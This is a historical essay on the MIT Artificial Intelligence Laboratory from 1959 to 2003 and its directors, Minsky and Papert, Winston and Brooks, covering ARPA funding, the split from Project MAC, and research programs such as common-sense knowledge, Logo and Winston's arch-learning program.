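# The directors of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory: Minsky and Papert, Winston, and Brooks

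## The laboratory and who directed it, 1959 to 2003

Members of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, usually called the AI Lab, tried to build machines that could see, move, understand language and solve problems, and hoped to learn from them how human intelligence works. It was a separate laboratory from 1970 until July 1, 2003, when MIT merged it with the Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) to form the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert directed it together at first, followed by Patrick Winston, who had written his doctoral thesis with Minsky, and then the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The directors had different views on where research on intelligence should begin and how to run a laboratory.

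Many accounts, including Minsky's obituary in MIT News, date the laboratory's founding to 1959, but the AI Group that began that year was a group of researchers with no laboratory of their own. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline* reflects both descriptions by saying the AI Lab began in 1959 "as the AI project".

### The AI Group

Minsky and John McCarthy had known each other since graduate school, and both took part in the 1956 summer project on artificial intelligence that McCarthy organized at Dartmouth College. By 1959 both were on the MIT faculty, and they started the AI Group as its co-directors. There are two accounts of how they got their first support. Joel Moses, who joined the group as a graduate student, told one to Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001) for *A Marriage of Convenience*, a history that four MIT students wrote from interviews and archived memos. In Moses's version, Minsky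 and McCarthy met the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics in a corridor and asked for $50,000, and the director agreed immediately.

Minsky gave the other version in *Setting up the AI lab with John McCarthy*, recorded in 2011. He and McCarthy ran into Jerome Wiesner and mentioned that they needed help. Wiesner sent them to someone who gave them access to a computer, and someone else found them a room. Minsky thought Wiesner might just have become president of MIT, but that cannot be right, because MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) dates the appointment to July 1, 1971. Both accounts were given some forty years or more after the event, so their details deserve little weight, but they agree that one casual conversation was enough to get Minsky and McCarthy started.

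The group's early work centered on LISP, a programming language that McCarthy had introduced in 1958 for computing with lists of symbols, and on programs that solved puzzles, did calculus or played chess. A progress report from the early 1960s, *Artificial Intelligence*, credits the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and MIT's Computation Center with funding the work.

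McCarthy left after three years because of computers. The Computation Center used batch processing, in which programmers handed over a deck of punched cards and came back later for the result. This made AI research nearly impossible, because a programmer looking for errors needed a dozen exchanges with the machine in an hour and was getting about one a day. In a memo of January 1, 1959, McCarthy proposed time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people at terminals, switching to others when one stops to think. A committee he came to lead recommended that MIT acquire a large computer for time-sharing.

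The administration stalled. The cost was high, and IBM had hinted that it could meet MIT's needs for little or nothing if MIT waited. MIT's president then asked for a new study of whether anyone wanted time-sharing. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy compared this to surveying ditchdiggers about the demand for steam shovels. He went to Stanford in the fall of 1962 and built an AI laboratory there.

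Papert, a mathematician, arrived soon afterward and took McCarthy's place beside Minsky. By April 1964 he was writing the group's progress report for the Research Laboratory of Electronics, Papert (1964), *Artificial Intelligence*. In the preceding report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky, Papert and colleagues wrote that they wanted machines to solve problems that people usually think require intelligence. Their method was to program a computer to handle the necessary abstractions directly, without simulating what might be going on in the brain.

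### Seven years in Project MAC

Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing effort, began on July 1, 1963, a year too late to keep McCarthy at MIT. Its director was Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US Defense Department had set up in 1958 after the launch of Sputnik, paid for it. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office and believed strongly in time-sharing, had urged Fano to start a large computing laboratory. Fano called it a project because he expected that professors would refuse to join if they had to give up their existing laboratories. MAC stood for both Multiple-Access Computer, which referred to time-sharing, and Machine-Aided Cognition, which covered the AI work.

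The AI Group joined at once. Minsky had good reason to join, since the group was guaranteed a third of the budget. The first contract was for $2.2 million, so a third was about $730,000, roughly fifteen times the $50,000 in Moses's story. Chiou and colleagues say the group's funding grew by two orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

The partnership lasted seven years, and Chiou and colleagues found no single quarrel that ended it. The differences over computing are the best documented. Project MAC first ran a time-sharing system called CTSS, which could serve about 30 people at once. It then put its main effort into a successor, Multics, designed with Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric to serve hundreds. The AI Group instead needed a machine that could respond instantly to a few users while controlling cameras and robot arms.

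By 1967 the group's leaders could see that Multics was years away, and Minsky decided that they needed their own system. His programmers were used to having a whole computer to themselves and hated the idea of sharing one. One reportedly threatened to destroy the machine if anyone made him do it. Edward Fredkin, a colleague of Minsky's, spent months persuading Richard Greenblatt, the leading programmer. Greenblatt and Stewart Nelson then wrote the core of the system in a few weeks. They called it the Incompatible Timesharing System, or ITS, as a joke on CTSS, the Compatible Time-Sharing System. From then on the group could do its computing without Project MAC.

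Money and space caused more friction. Jerome Saltzer, who worked on Multics, recalled that it was "soaking up all of the money" and that the AI researchers could not see why it mattered to them. In a memo to Licklider, by then director of Project MAC, Minsky complained that the AI group's funds reached it too slowly. He warned that if they could not agree, the group would ask ARPA to separate its money from Project MAC's. Chiou and colleagues place this memo after the decision to split, but its conditional wording reads more like part of a negotiation that was still open. In another memo, from 1970, Minsky protested that a different research group had secured floor space well before it needed any, while his own faced "self-inundation and collapse of our computer facility".

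The two groups also had different purposes. Winston, who was a graduate student at the time, later said that Project MAC existed to advance the art of computation, while the AI Group existed to understand intelligence in computational terms. Fano's people treated a time-sharing system as the research itself, whereas Minsky's treated it as equipment.

McCarthy recalled that the two organizations "didn't get along very well". He blamed a clash between an AI group full of hackers (enthusiasts who lived for programming) and a project run by executives who sometimes had little connection with the science. He was a friend of one side and was three thousand miles away at Stanford, but people from both sides told Chiou and colleagues much the same thing. The separation was quiet, and Winston said the graduate students hardly noticed it. It changed who applied for the money and who divided it, but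 little in anyone's daily work.

### The provost's letter of 1971

The new name was in use before MIT announced it. The staff list in Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, was still headed "Project MAC, Artificial Intelligence Group". By December 1970 their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) was headed "A.I. Lab". The proposal's contract number differs in its last digits from those in Project MAC's *Progress Report IX*, which covers 1971–72, so the two organizations were by then receiving their ARPA money separately.

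Wiesner (1971), by then MIT's provost, announced "the formal establishment of an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory" in a letter to faculty and staff dated January 25. He dated the group's origin to 1958, a year earlier than most accounts do, and traced it through the Research Laboratory of Electronics, the Computation Center and Project MAC. He wrote that it had grown to the point where it was natural to manage it separately. He did not mention the disputes over money and space.

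Wiesner named Minsky, of the electrical engineering department, and Papert, of the mathematics department, as co-directors. He said the laboratory's central concern was theories of problem-solving and of other general principles of intellectual activity, "for both machines and organisms". Its experimental work at the time dealt with natural language, robotics, machine vision, learning and elementary education. The laboratory also did theoretical studies of why some things are harder to compute in practice than others.

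Elementary education was the one subject on that list for which Wiesner said the laboratory was seeking broader support. The laboratory's existing funders were ARPA, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration and the National Science Foundation. The laboratory stayed at 545 Technology Square, where it continued to share the eighth and ninth floors with Project MAC.

### What a director controlled

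Directing such a laboratory meant more than it would in most university departments because of how ARPA funded research. The National Science Foundation typically gave a research program tens of thousands of dollars. ARPA was willing to give millions to a laboratory as a whole, in one large grant that the director then divided among its projects. People came to call this an umbrella contract.

McCarthy described to Aspray how ARPA funded his laboratory at Stanford. The laboratory sent in a fairly detailed proposal, and ARPA gave it less money than it had asked for, under a contract with a very short statement of work. ARPA never told him what to leave out, and once the money had arrived, it never criticized or tried to influence what he did with it. He said he had not stretched this freedom far and did not think he had ever funded anything outside his proposals. Chiou and colleagues describe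 the same model at MIT.

A director could therefore start a line of research, or continue an unfashionable one, without persuading a panel of outside reviewers that it deserved a grant. He could also buy machines, which were expensive. McCarthy estimated that the computer he wanted cost about as much as thirty people working for a year, and one memory unit in Minsky's group eventually cost $400,000.

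This explains much of what the AI Group gained by becoming a separate laboratory in 1970. Inside Project MAC, it was guaranteed a third of the budget, but this was an exception to ARPA's usual practice of letting the project's director decide, and the money still passed through Project MAC's administration. As a separate laboratory, it could write its own proposals and be sure that the whole award went to AI. The obvious weakness was that so much depended on one funder. The arrangement nevertheless continued after Minsky and Papert's directorship. Forbus, a graduate student at the laboratory while Winston was director, remembered it as running on DARPA money (Forbus 2020).

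### The directors

| Years | Director | Name at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1962 | Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy | AI Group |
| about 1963–1970 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert | AI Group, within Project MAC |
| 1970–1972 (end date disputed) | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert | AI Lab |
| 1972–1997 (start date disputed) | Patrick Winston | AI Lab |
| 1997–2003 | Rodney Brooks | AI Lab |
| 2003–2007 | Rodney Brooks | CSAIL |

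The later rows are well supported. MIT News' *Brooks, Freidberg new area heads* reported in September 1997 that MIT had named Brooks, associate director since July 1993, to succeed Winston. MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* lists the years he directed both laboratories. The 2003 merger, on the fortieth anniversary of Project MAC, reunited the project's two halves in a laboratory of more than 600 people.

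Most sources say Winston became director in 1972. They include MIT News' *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies*; MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston*, which notes that he had finished his doctorate only two years before; and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Patrick Winston*, a profile from his lifetime. The IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* gives the same year for the end of Minsky's directorship.

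But in October 1997, MIT News' *Speakers discuss past, present and future of AI* described Winston as director "from 1975 through June 1997". Winston was still on the faculty and could have corrected it. A Franklin Institute biography of Minsky gives a third version, in which Minsky co-directed the laboratory until 1974.

Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973), which is dated June 1973 and carries only their names, is weak evidence for a later date. Senior researchers can sign a proposal without running the laboratory, and since this one asks for money for 1973, they may have written it some months before June. An LCS brochure that MIT CSAIL keeps online shows Winston as director and lists Minsky and Papert among the faculty, but it is undated, so it can't be used to decide between 1972 and 1975.

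I think 1972 is the more likely date, though the sources that agree on it may not be independent, because biographical notes tend to copy one another. MIT's annual reports are the natural place to check. The 1970–71 report lists Minsky and Papert with their new title in its personnel pages, so Winston's appointment should appear in MIT's *Report of the President and the Chancellor Issue 1972-1973* (1973) or a volume close to it. Whichever date is right, Minsky cannot have given up the directorship to help found the MIT Media Lab, which he and Papert later joined, because it opened in 1985, ten years after even the latest of these dates.

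## Minsky and Papert: common sense, and a laboratory with little management

Minsky and Papert's proposal to ARPA for 1973, which the laboratory also issued as AI Memo 284, is the best guide to what they thought the laboratory was for. They wrote it at the end of their directorship or soon afterward. Their earlier proposals had dealt mostly with general problems, but in this one they tried to describe specific projects and what might come of them.

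### Many parts and no single principle

Minsky and Papert described an intelligence as a complex system of many separate, interacting parts. They thought the only way to understand or reproduce it was to work on those parts specifically. They did not expect any principle to explain intelligence the way Newton's laws explain why planets move in ellipses, and they called the hope of finding one a "chimera". Minsky still held this view in the mid-1980s, when he wrote in *The Society of Mind* that one can build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lives* quoted the line after his death.

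Minsky and Papert themselves raised the worry that the parts of intelligence might never run out, asking whether there were tens, hundreds or millions of problems to solve. They estimated informally, without a calculation, that intelligence has many subsystems but fewer than an Apollo mission, and that the laboratory had already looked at a significant fraction of them. They proposed to test whether the number was manageable by building demonstrations that put many of the parts into one machine.

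Many of the parts would need common-sense knowledge. Scientists keep their knowledge in handbooks and teach it in schools, but nobody had done this for what "everyone knows", such as that you can make room in a box by rearranging its contents. MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, "father of artificial intelligence," dies at 88* (2016) gives another example, that you can drag an object with a string by pulling the string but not by pushing it.

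Minsky and Papert agreed up to a point with the suggestion that a machine should pick up such things informally, as children do. But they argued that even to understand this suggestion, researchers would have to describe more explicitly what kinds of knowledge a child acquires and what processes could acquire it. This is a good answer to someone who has no learning method to propose, but it would be weaker if someone built a machine that learned common sense without its builders having described any of it.

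They also doubted that formal logic alone was enough. Mitch Marcus, one of their students, was working on sentences like "A bird can fly". A logician might translate this as "if X is a bird, then X can fly", which is false of ostriches and of birds with broken wings. "Typical birds can fly" is better, but knowing what is typical requires knowledge about birds, which no new logical symbol can supply. Minsky and Papert suspected that the answer was to use large descriptions of how things usually happen, which they called scenarios. Minsky developed a similar idea in AI Memo 306 of June 1974, where he called such structures frames.

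The proposal also gives evidence of how hard this would be. Eugene Charniak was studying what a reader must know to follow a children's story. In one, Janet decides to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back". A reader knows at once that "it" is the new top. Charniak's first rule was that if someone might not like a present, one should watch for its return to the store. Then he changed the story so that Penny says only that Jack will make Janet take it back. Without an earlier hint that Jack won't like the top, the rule is never triggered, but readers still understand. Charniak loosened the rule, but found he could construct many more variations that the original version didn't cover. If one fact about presents takes this much work, each subsystem may need an enormous amount of knowledge, and the task would be hard even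 with a modest number of them.

### The circuit-board milestone

Minsky and Papert committed themselves most firmly to a demonstration in which a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand would repair a circuit board. Someone would tell the computer that a diode seemed to be defective, probably the third in the row on the left, and ask it to check the diode and replace it if necessary. The computer would have no diagram or other description of that board, and the board would have no special marks to help the camera. The person could use any wording that a human technician who was not particularly smart would accept as a clear instruction.

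The computer would first have to see the parts on the board. The laboratory's vision system could analyze scenes of blocks, wedges and pyramids with flat, uniform surfaces, but electronic components have curves, highlights, colors and stripes, and they cast shadows. Earlier programmers had treated shadows as a nuisance, but Minsky and Papert wanted to use them. For example, as the hand came down toward a component, the gap between the hand and its shadow would show how soon the hand would touch the component.

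Next it would have to understand the instruction. The starting point was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that could handle complicated English sentences as long as they were about a small world of blocks. SHRDLU would need to learn about electronics. To handle "probably", it would have to keep track of what is possible as well as what is true, and to handle "I think", it would need a model of the speaker, who may be mistaken. It would also have to connect "the third in the row" with something in the camera's picture, so the language and vision programs would need a common way of representing the board.

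Then it would have to do the work. The laboratory had a mechanical wrist that sensed force along six axes, and D. Silver had recently used it to turn cranks and screw on nuts. Minsky and Papert said only that the hand's abilities would have to grow along with the vision system's. Their list of sub-goals does not include a way to test a diode, although the instruction first asks for the diode to be checked. The list does include better programming languages and debugging tools, which an observer would never notice but which Minsky and Papert considered just as vital and difficult.

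Minsky and Papert were strict about what would count as progress. They wrote that using SHRDLU to pass English commands to the vision system would impress visitors but was "really quite easy". They thought it would mean much more if a person could give the vision program useful advice in English, such as to look more carefully in the shadow of a certain cube.

Other milestones included a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee, a program that could describe a cartoon in words, and a version of SHRDLU that people could extend by describing the extension to it in English. Minsky and Papert declined to predict a date for each one, but they wrote that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". They therefore expected every milestone to be reached by about the middle of 1976, even though they also said that some were much more difficult than the circuit board.

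It was too optimistic, judging by what Minsky wrote ten years later. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a short 1983 memoir for a reissue of the laboratory's memos, he listed the fields that had grown out of AI. He still described intelligent robotics as an industry that would soon be enormous, and he expected work on understanding language to enter mainstream linguistics "fairly soon". He did not mention a machine that repaired circuit boards, and he thought the problems already in view could fill another hundred years.

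Minsky was even more cautious in his longer forecasts. In early 1986 the writer Stewart Brand asked him when machine intelligence would catch up with human intelligence, and he answered, "Between 100 and 300 years" (Brand 1987, *The Media Lab*). This does not contradict the 1973 forecast, since matching a human mind is a far bigger task than replacing a diode, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of what was necessary.

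### Papert, children and Logo

Papert shared Minsky's interest in machines, but he cared most about how children learn. From 1958 through 1963 he worked in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their own knowledge and test it as they go. Papert met Minsky in 1961 at a conference in England, where they presented surprisingly similar papers on machine learning, and he arrived at MIT in January 1964. These dates come from *History of Logo* (2020), by Solomon, Harvey and colleagues. Cynthia Solomon, the first author, co-invented Logo, so this is an insider's history.

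Logo was the first programming language explicitly for children. Papert and Solomon designed it in 1966 with Wallace Feurzeig and Daniel Bobrow at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company. In the summer of 1969 Papert and Solomon left the company's project and started a Logo Group inside the AI Lab. The group became known for the turtle, a small robot that children steered by writing programs, and for an on-screen version of it.

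One of the first projects shows what Papert hoped for. In 1968–69 a class of twelve-year-olds wrote programs that made up sentences by picking words at random from lists. They expected sentences like "fat guinea pigs bite fat cats" but got "geese fat worms geese jumping", because they had paid no attention to which words were nouns and which were verbs. Nobody had to point out the mistake. The children already knew how to make sentences, but to fix the program they had to state rules they had been following without thinking. Solomon and colleagues recalled children often exclaiming that this was why words were called nouns and verbs.

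This was closely connected to the laboratory's work on common sense, in which researchers were also trying to state what people know without thinking about it. Mistakes were central to both. Gerald Sussman, a graduate student, was writing a program called HACKER that improved other programs by repairing them when they failed. In one example, a program has to put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. The program moves the pyramid onto the blue block and then can't lift the blue block. Sussman's remedy, which applied to programs in general, was to protect whatever the main goal depends on before starting on a sub-goal.

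Ira Goldstein, also a graduate student, planned a program that would watch a beginner write in Logo and explain what had gone wrong. For example, a beginner's program that counts down by twos and stops only at zero will never stop if it starts at seven. Minsky and Papert wanted the machine to work this out as a person would, by knowing that subtracting two never turns an odd number into an even one, rather than by proving it with an equation. They thought that making such intuitive ideas explicit enough to program also made them easier to teach. They expected to design a language within the year that was clear enough for a child and powerful enough for AI research.

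Little of this appears in the laboratory's memos. Minsky gave the simplest reason, that the education work had its own series of papers. The National Science Foundation also paid for most of the work, so it takes up only a short section at the end of the proposal to ARPA. The National Institute of Education and the National Science Foundation funded *A Case Study of a Young Child Doing Turtle Graphics in LOGO*, for which the Logo Group watched a seven-year-old use the turtle over a weekend in 1975. Some of the work never appeared in any series. Minsky spent three years building a powerful personal computer that ran Logo and never got around to writing about it.

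In later life Minsky remembered Papert as having started his own laboratory. Solomon and colleagues say that people often called the Logo Group a lab but that it always remained part of the AI Lab. Both accounts may be partly right. Minsky explained in *The beginning of the Media Lab at MIT* (2011) that rooms for young children had to meet different building codes, with more fire exits, so the group may well have had separate quarters.

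### Running the place

Minsky disliked making management decisions, and he and Papert arranged things so that neither had to make many. If someone came with a request, whichever of them was there said yes or no. Minsky recalled in *The great benefit of having a co-director* (2011) that if he couldn't decide, he went home and left it to Papert. He had worked the same way with McCarthy. They had not always reached the same decision, but each could guess how the other would think.

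Minsky came to believe that other laboratories were making a mistake by having only one director. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that a person who directs a laboratory alone usually stops producing science and runs out of ideas, and that after a few years the director of a great laboratory has lost touch and become "a big liability". He thought two directors could avoid this, because either could go back to research while the other took over.

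He had little to compare it with, since as far as he knew every other laboratory had one director. Later events at his own laboratory gave his argument some support. He noticed that Winston published fewer papers after becoming director, though he added that Winston's influence on students and staff kept growing. But co-directing worked partly because Minsky and Papert tended to give the same answer to most questions, and it also depended on a third person.

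Russell Noftsker, an engineer, handled most of the laboratory's daily administration. Minsky gave him credit in 1983, joking that Noftsker could read scientific minds. In *How things got done at the AI lab*, Minsky (2011) recalled that he would mention that something needed doing and it would happen, which gave him the illusion that it had happened spontaneously. He learned about the people who had filled out the forms and persuaded others to help only when he later ran into former students. Minsky and Papert could both keep doing science only because someone else did much of a director's job.

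Undergraduates built most of the computer systems. Sussman, later a graduate student, was one of them. He told Chiou and colleagues that he had wandered in and started writing a program on a computer that would learn tic-tac-toe. When Minsky walked up, Sussman expected to be thrown out, but Minsky asked what he was doing and offered to pay him for it. As a freshman, Sussman sat on the committee that chose the supplier for the laboratory's $400,000 memory. Tom Knight, who had also joined as a freshman, built a display system when the group needed one.

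The hackers could change the system without submitting proposals or even telling anyone. Papert thought there was no other way to work with them. He told Brand that you got nowhere by telling them what to do, but you could engage their interest. Minsky supervised his graduate students almost as loosely, through occasional meetings. He was more active in protecting people from rules. When an administrator from Project MAC found beer cans in the trash and objected that MIT did not allow drinking in the laboratory, Minsky told him with a straight face that the cans were microwave antennas.

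The method produced good systems. Knight said the group's time-sharing system, ITS, ran for six to eight months at a time on hardware he compared to a house of cards. The witnesses also describe several drawbacks.

The laboratory left a poor record of its work. Chiou and colleagues found only one thesis, from 1976, that had anything to do with the computer systems. Minsky listed projects that left no written trace, including eyeglasses with tiny screens and a wireless terminal that was soon stolen. He thought the most important ideas were often the least likely to be written down, because people could explain them to each other in a few moments. He almost didn't write his memo on frames, which became one of the laboratory's most influential, because everyone he told said the idea was obvious. He wrote it only after he met someone who didn't like the idea.

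The laboratory also disrupted some students' studies. Greenblatt spent so much time there that he failed out of MIT, and Knight took about ten years to get his degree. There was some tension between the graduate students, who wanted to publish and finish their degrees, and the hackers, who thought the graduate students merely sat around theorizing. David Silver first turned up at fourteen and annoyed the researchers by getting results they could not. He was very likely the D. Silver whose work with the mechanical wrist appears in the proposal to ARPA.

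The loose management also worsened relations with the rest of Project MAC. Anyone there who wanted to add a feature to Multics had to present it formally to three people, while the hackers next door changed whatever they liked. Sometimes the hackers broke into Project MAC's older system, printed out the users' passwords and pushed the list under an administrator's door. Chiou and colleagues report that supervision was so loose that Fano, Project MAC's director, sometimes scolded the hackers himself. Minsky wrote the funding proposals but did not know the details of his group's budget. Winston judged that Minsky and Papert had "neither the talent nor the interest in management".

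### The move to the Media Lab

Winston became director long before Minsky helped found the MIT Media Lab, although encyclopedia entries on Winston say he became director because Minsky left to help found it.

The Media Lab grew out of the Architecture Machine Group, which Nicholas Negroponte ran in MIT's architecture department. Negroponte recruited Minsky, Papert and a few other professors as it expanded, and by June 1985 Brand had heard that both men were coming. MIT News describes Minsky as a founding member in 1985, and Papert was also among the original faculty. According to the Franklin Institute, Minsky remained Donner Professor of Science, a chair he had held since 1974, until 1989 and became Toshiba Professor of Media Arts and Sciences at the Media Lab in 1990.

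Minsky continued much the same work. When Brand visited in early 1986, Minsky was finishing *The Society of Mind* and teaching students on the Vivarium, a project led by the computer scientist Alan Kay to build a simulated world of animals for schoolchildren. He was also helping Negroponte choose projects that might lead to new theory. He said the Media Lab would have to be better than a toy company, because so many clever people were already doing the easy things with computers, and that toy companies were very good.

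Papert took Logo into the Hennigan School in Boston, which had about 100 computers for 220 pupils. Children there could spend an hour or two a day at a computer, compared with about an hour a week typically in the city's schools. They built LEGO cars and ran them down a track, and they discovered averaging because the same car went a different distance each time. Six months into the project, Papert invited 46 fifth-graders to see a new version of Logo on a Saturday morning, and all but three came. Papert told Brand that it was too soon to know what real difference the computers would make.

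Neither man seems to have left a first-hand explanation of why he moved. In a 2011 account, Minsky explained how Negroponte recruited them and said that Papert had wanted to try out his theories on actual children, but he did not say why he accepted. Negroponte's explanation was that the founders did not fit in elsewhere. In Xconomy's *Negroponte on the Media Lab’s 25th* (2010), he called them outcasts and recalled that MIT's provost said "Bless your heart" when he told him Papert was joining. Negroponte was describing the whole group, and he enjoyed the comparison with the Impressionist painters whom the Paris art establishment had rejected, so this is weak evidence about Minsky or Papert in particular.

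The encyclopedias' story is wrong, because Winston had been director for at least ten years when the Media Lab opened in 1985. Planning for the lab also began too late to explain why Minsky left. In *The New E-xpressionists*, a section of his book *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995) wrote that it took almost seven years to raise the money, put up the building and assemble the faculty, which dates the start of planning to about 1978. He said that the founders themselves came together in the early 1980s.

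Minsky may have added to the confusion in 2011, when he recalled that he and Papert "had run the Media Lab for some years" before Negroponte's laboratory began. He must have meant the AI Lab. He also placed Negroponte's expansion in the 1950s. His 1983 account is more useful because he wrote it before the Media Lab opened. Winston was already director by then, and Minsky attributed the change to ARPA having become harder to deal with.

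## Winston: 25 years of varied research under defense contracts

### The handover

Patrick Winston was 29 when he took over the laboratory from Minsky and Papert, if the usual date of 1972 is right. He and Minsky later gave different explanations for the change.

In his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, Minsky wrote that he and Papert made Winston director because he could deal with a change at ARPA that they could not. Minsky's friends had run ARPA's computing office in the 1960s, first Licklider, who had once taught him psychology, and then people like Ivan Sutherland and Larry Roberts, whom he counted among the laboratory's former students. In the early 1970s the mood at ARPA changed "for a time". The laboratory became harder to fund and administer, and ARPA tried to influence what went into its proposals. Minsky suspected that nobody had found another brilliant young scientist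 willing to spend time in Washington.

Winston attributed the change of director to Minsky and Papert themselves, telling Chiou and colleagues in November 2001 that they had no talent for management and no interest in it. In February 2019, at a celebration of MIT's new college of computing, he joked that some people said he had arranged a coup d'état and others that he had been tricked into the job, MIT Technology Review reported in *Patrick Winston* (2019).

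Minsky's explanation of 1983 and Winston's of 2001 fit together fairly well. Both men thought the trouble was administration, and neither suggested that Minsky and Papert wanted to stay. But Minsky had disliked management for a decade without giving up the post, so only his explanation accounts for the timing. He also had a reason to prefer it, since in it he blames ARPA and compliments Winston, who was still running the laboratory. By 2001 Winston had spent 25 years doing the work his predecessors avoided, and he may have been inclined to notice how little of it they had done. Nothing in Minsky's account supports a coup, and the trick is easier to believe because the job was largely what Minsky and Papert least wanted to do.

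ARPA's best-known tightening came too late to explain a handover in 1972. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives George Heilmeier as the first prominent example of a director who took a narrow view of what was useful to the military services, but he took charge only in 1975. Either Minsky and Papert were reacting to an earlier, milder change, or Minsky mixed up the two periods when he wrote about them in 1983.

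### Learning what an arch is

Winston agreed with Minsky that an intelligent machine needs explicit descriptions of things, and he wanted to know how a machine could learn them. For his 1970 thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, he wrote programs that described scenes of toy blocks and used the descriptions to learn new concepts. His standard example was an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. He was still teaching this example forty years later, in *Lecture 15* of his introductory course on artificial intelligence.

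The teacher first shows the program a picture of an arch. The program turns the picture into a network of parts and relations, in which each upright supports the top and the top is a white brick. It cannot yet determine which of these facts matter.

Next the teacher shows the program the same blocks with the top no longer resting on the uprights, and tells it that this is not an arch. Winston called such a case a near miss. The program compares the two networks and finds that they differ only in the missing support relations, so it changes "supports" to "must support". Then the teacher puts the top back but pushes the uprights together, and again says that this is not an arch. The only difference is that the uprights now touch, so the program adds that they must not touch.

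Good examples have the opposite effect. If the teacher shows an arch with a red top, the program records that the top may be white or red. If a blue one follows, and the program's world has only those three colors, it records that the top may be any color. When the top is a wedge instead of a brick, the program consults a hierarchy of categories in which bricks and wedges are kinds of toy block, toy blocks are toys, and toys are physical objects. It then allows only a brick or a wedge, which is a more cautious generalization than allowing any physical object.

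A good example makes the description more general, and a near miss makes it more specific. The method depends on the near miss failing in just one respect. If the top had fallen off and the uprights were also touching, the program could not determine which fault spoiled the arch. The teacher therefore has to know the program's current description and choose the next case to suit it. Minsky said in a film from the time that "it takes a good teacher" but that the machine could learn very fast.

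Winston contrasted this with neural networks and other methods that take thousands of examples and learn very little from each. But Ryszard Michalski, a friend of his at the University of Illinois, had used the same kinds of steps in a program that received all its examples at once, and it produced descriptions of soybean diseases that were better than those in the plant pathology books. Winston thought this was a good way to tackle practical problems, because computers have plenty of memory. People have much less, so he thought learning from one well-chosen case at a time deserved more credit as a model of human learning.

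This is a reasonable defense, but the program had a lot of help besides the teacher's. Its builder had already supplied the ideas of supporting, touching and being a wedge, and it could never have learned a concept that needed a relation missing from its vocabulary. Winston told his students that the first step in writing such a program was to get off the picture and "into symbol land", where it was clearer which parts were important. A program that learns from symbols needs something else to turn the picture into them.

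Nobody can run the original now. Kenneth Forbus, who came to the laboratory as a freshman, explained why in Forbus and Finlayson's *Patrick Henry Winston* (2020). Disk space was scarce, so a program called the Grim File Reaper deleted files that nobody had touched for a while. Deleted files were supposed to be recoverable from magnetic tape, but tape was expensive, so the staff reused it.

Minsky noticed that Winston published less after becoming director, but Winston kept doing research. In a January 1978 report, he was still asking how a teacher and a student should divide the work of passing on knowledge. By 1983 he had a system that reasoned by analogy. It converted simplified English into a network, searched its memory for an earlier situation like the new one, matched the two by what caused what, and made an if-then rule from the result. Some of these rules were unreliable, so Winston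 had the system block a rule when its existing knowledge counted against it. He took the idea from Minsky, who thought a mind contains "censors" that do much the same.

Winston later turned to stories, which he thought accounted for much of human thinking and common sense. His group gave a program a summary of *Macbeth* and rules about causes. The program could infer that Duncan is dead because Macbeth killed him and, by connecting events much further apart, that Macbeth's victory is pyrrhic. By then most of the field had moved to statistical learning. In December 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he belonged to "the lunatic fringe that still works on symbolic reasoning".

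### Selling the whole and leaving the parts alone

Forbus arrived in the fall of 1973 and remembered that Winston had "just taken over", which fits a start in 1972 much better than one in 1975. Forbus thought the directorship was an unusual burden for an assistant professor, but said that Winston made the laboratory run more smoothly and kept it exciting. Winston looked young, and he sometimes passed himself off to visitors as a graduate student or his own secretary. When students came to see him, he might pretend to be waiting for Professor Winston too and agree with their complaints about him.

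His main task was to keep securing umbrella contracts from ARPA, which meant justifying the laboratory's work as a whole, including projects that might have looked useless to the military if their leaders had applied separately. Berthold Horn, who worked on machine vision at the laboratory throughout Winston's directorship, told MIT Technology Review that Winston knew creativity "can't be straitjacketed" and gave researchers a lot of freedom. Winston could also explain to the funders "how the work all fit together and could benefit the country".

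Forbus called Winston a master at writing proposals and learned the craft by helping with two as a graduate student. Gerald Sussman, by then a professor, told The Tech for *Professor Patrick Winston dies at 76* that Winston taught him which fights to pick and to know what he wanted from a meeting before he went to it. All three were praising a friend who had recently died, so they were unlikely to dwell on his failures, but they describe the same skill, which Minsky said he and Papert lacked.

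This freedom probably had limits. In *Oral history interview with Patrick H. Winston* (1990), Winston told the historian Arthur Norberg how DARPA's support had changed and how it had influenced the design of projects. *New Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, his report on two years of the laboratory's work, covers "productivity technology" alongside vision, language and learning, which may be an early sign of the pressure to be useful.

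Winston also became well connected in the defense world. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he sat on the Naval Research Advisory Committee from 1985 to 1990 and from 1994 to 2000, and led it for the last three of those years. One of the studies he chaired was about how the Navy could manage with fewer people.

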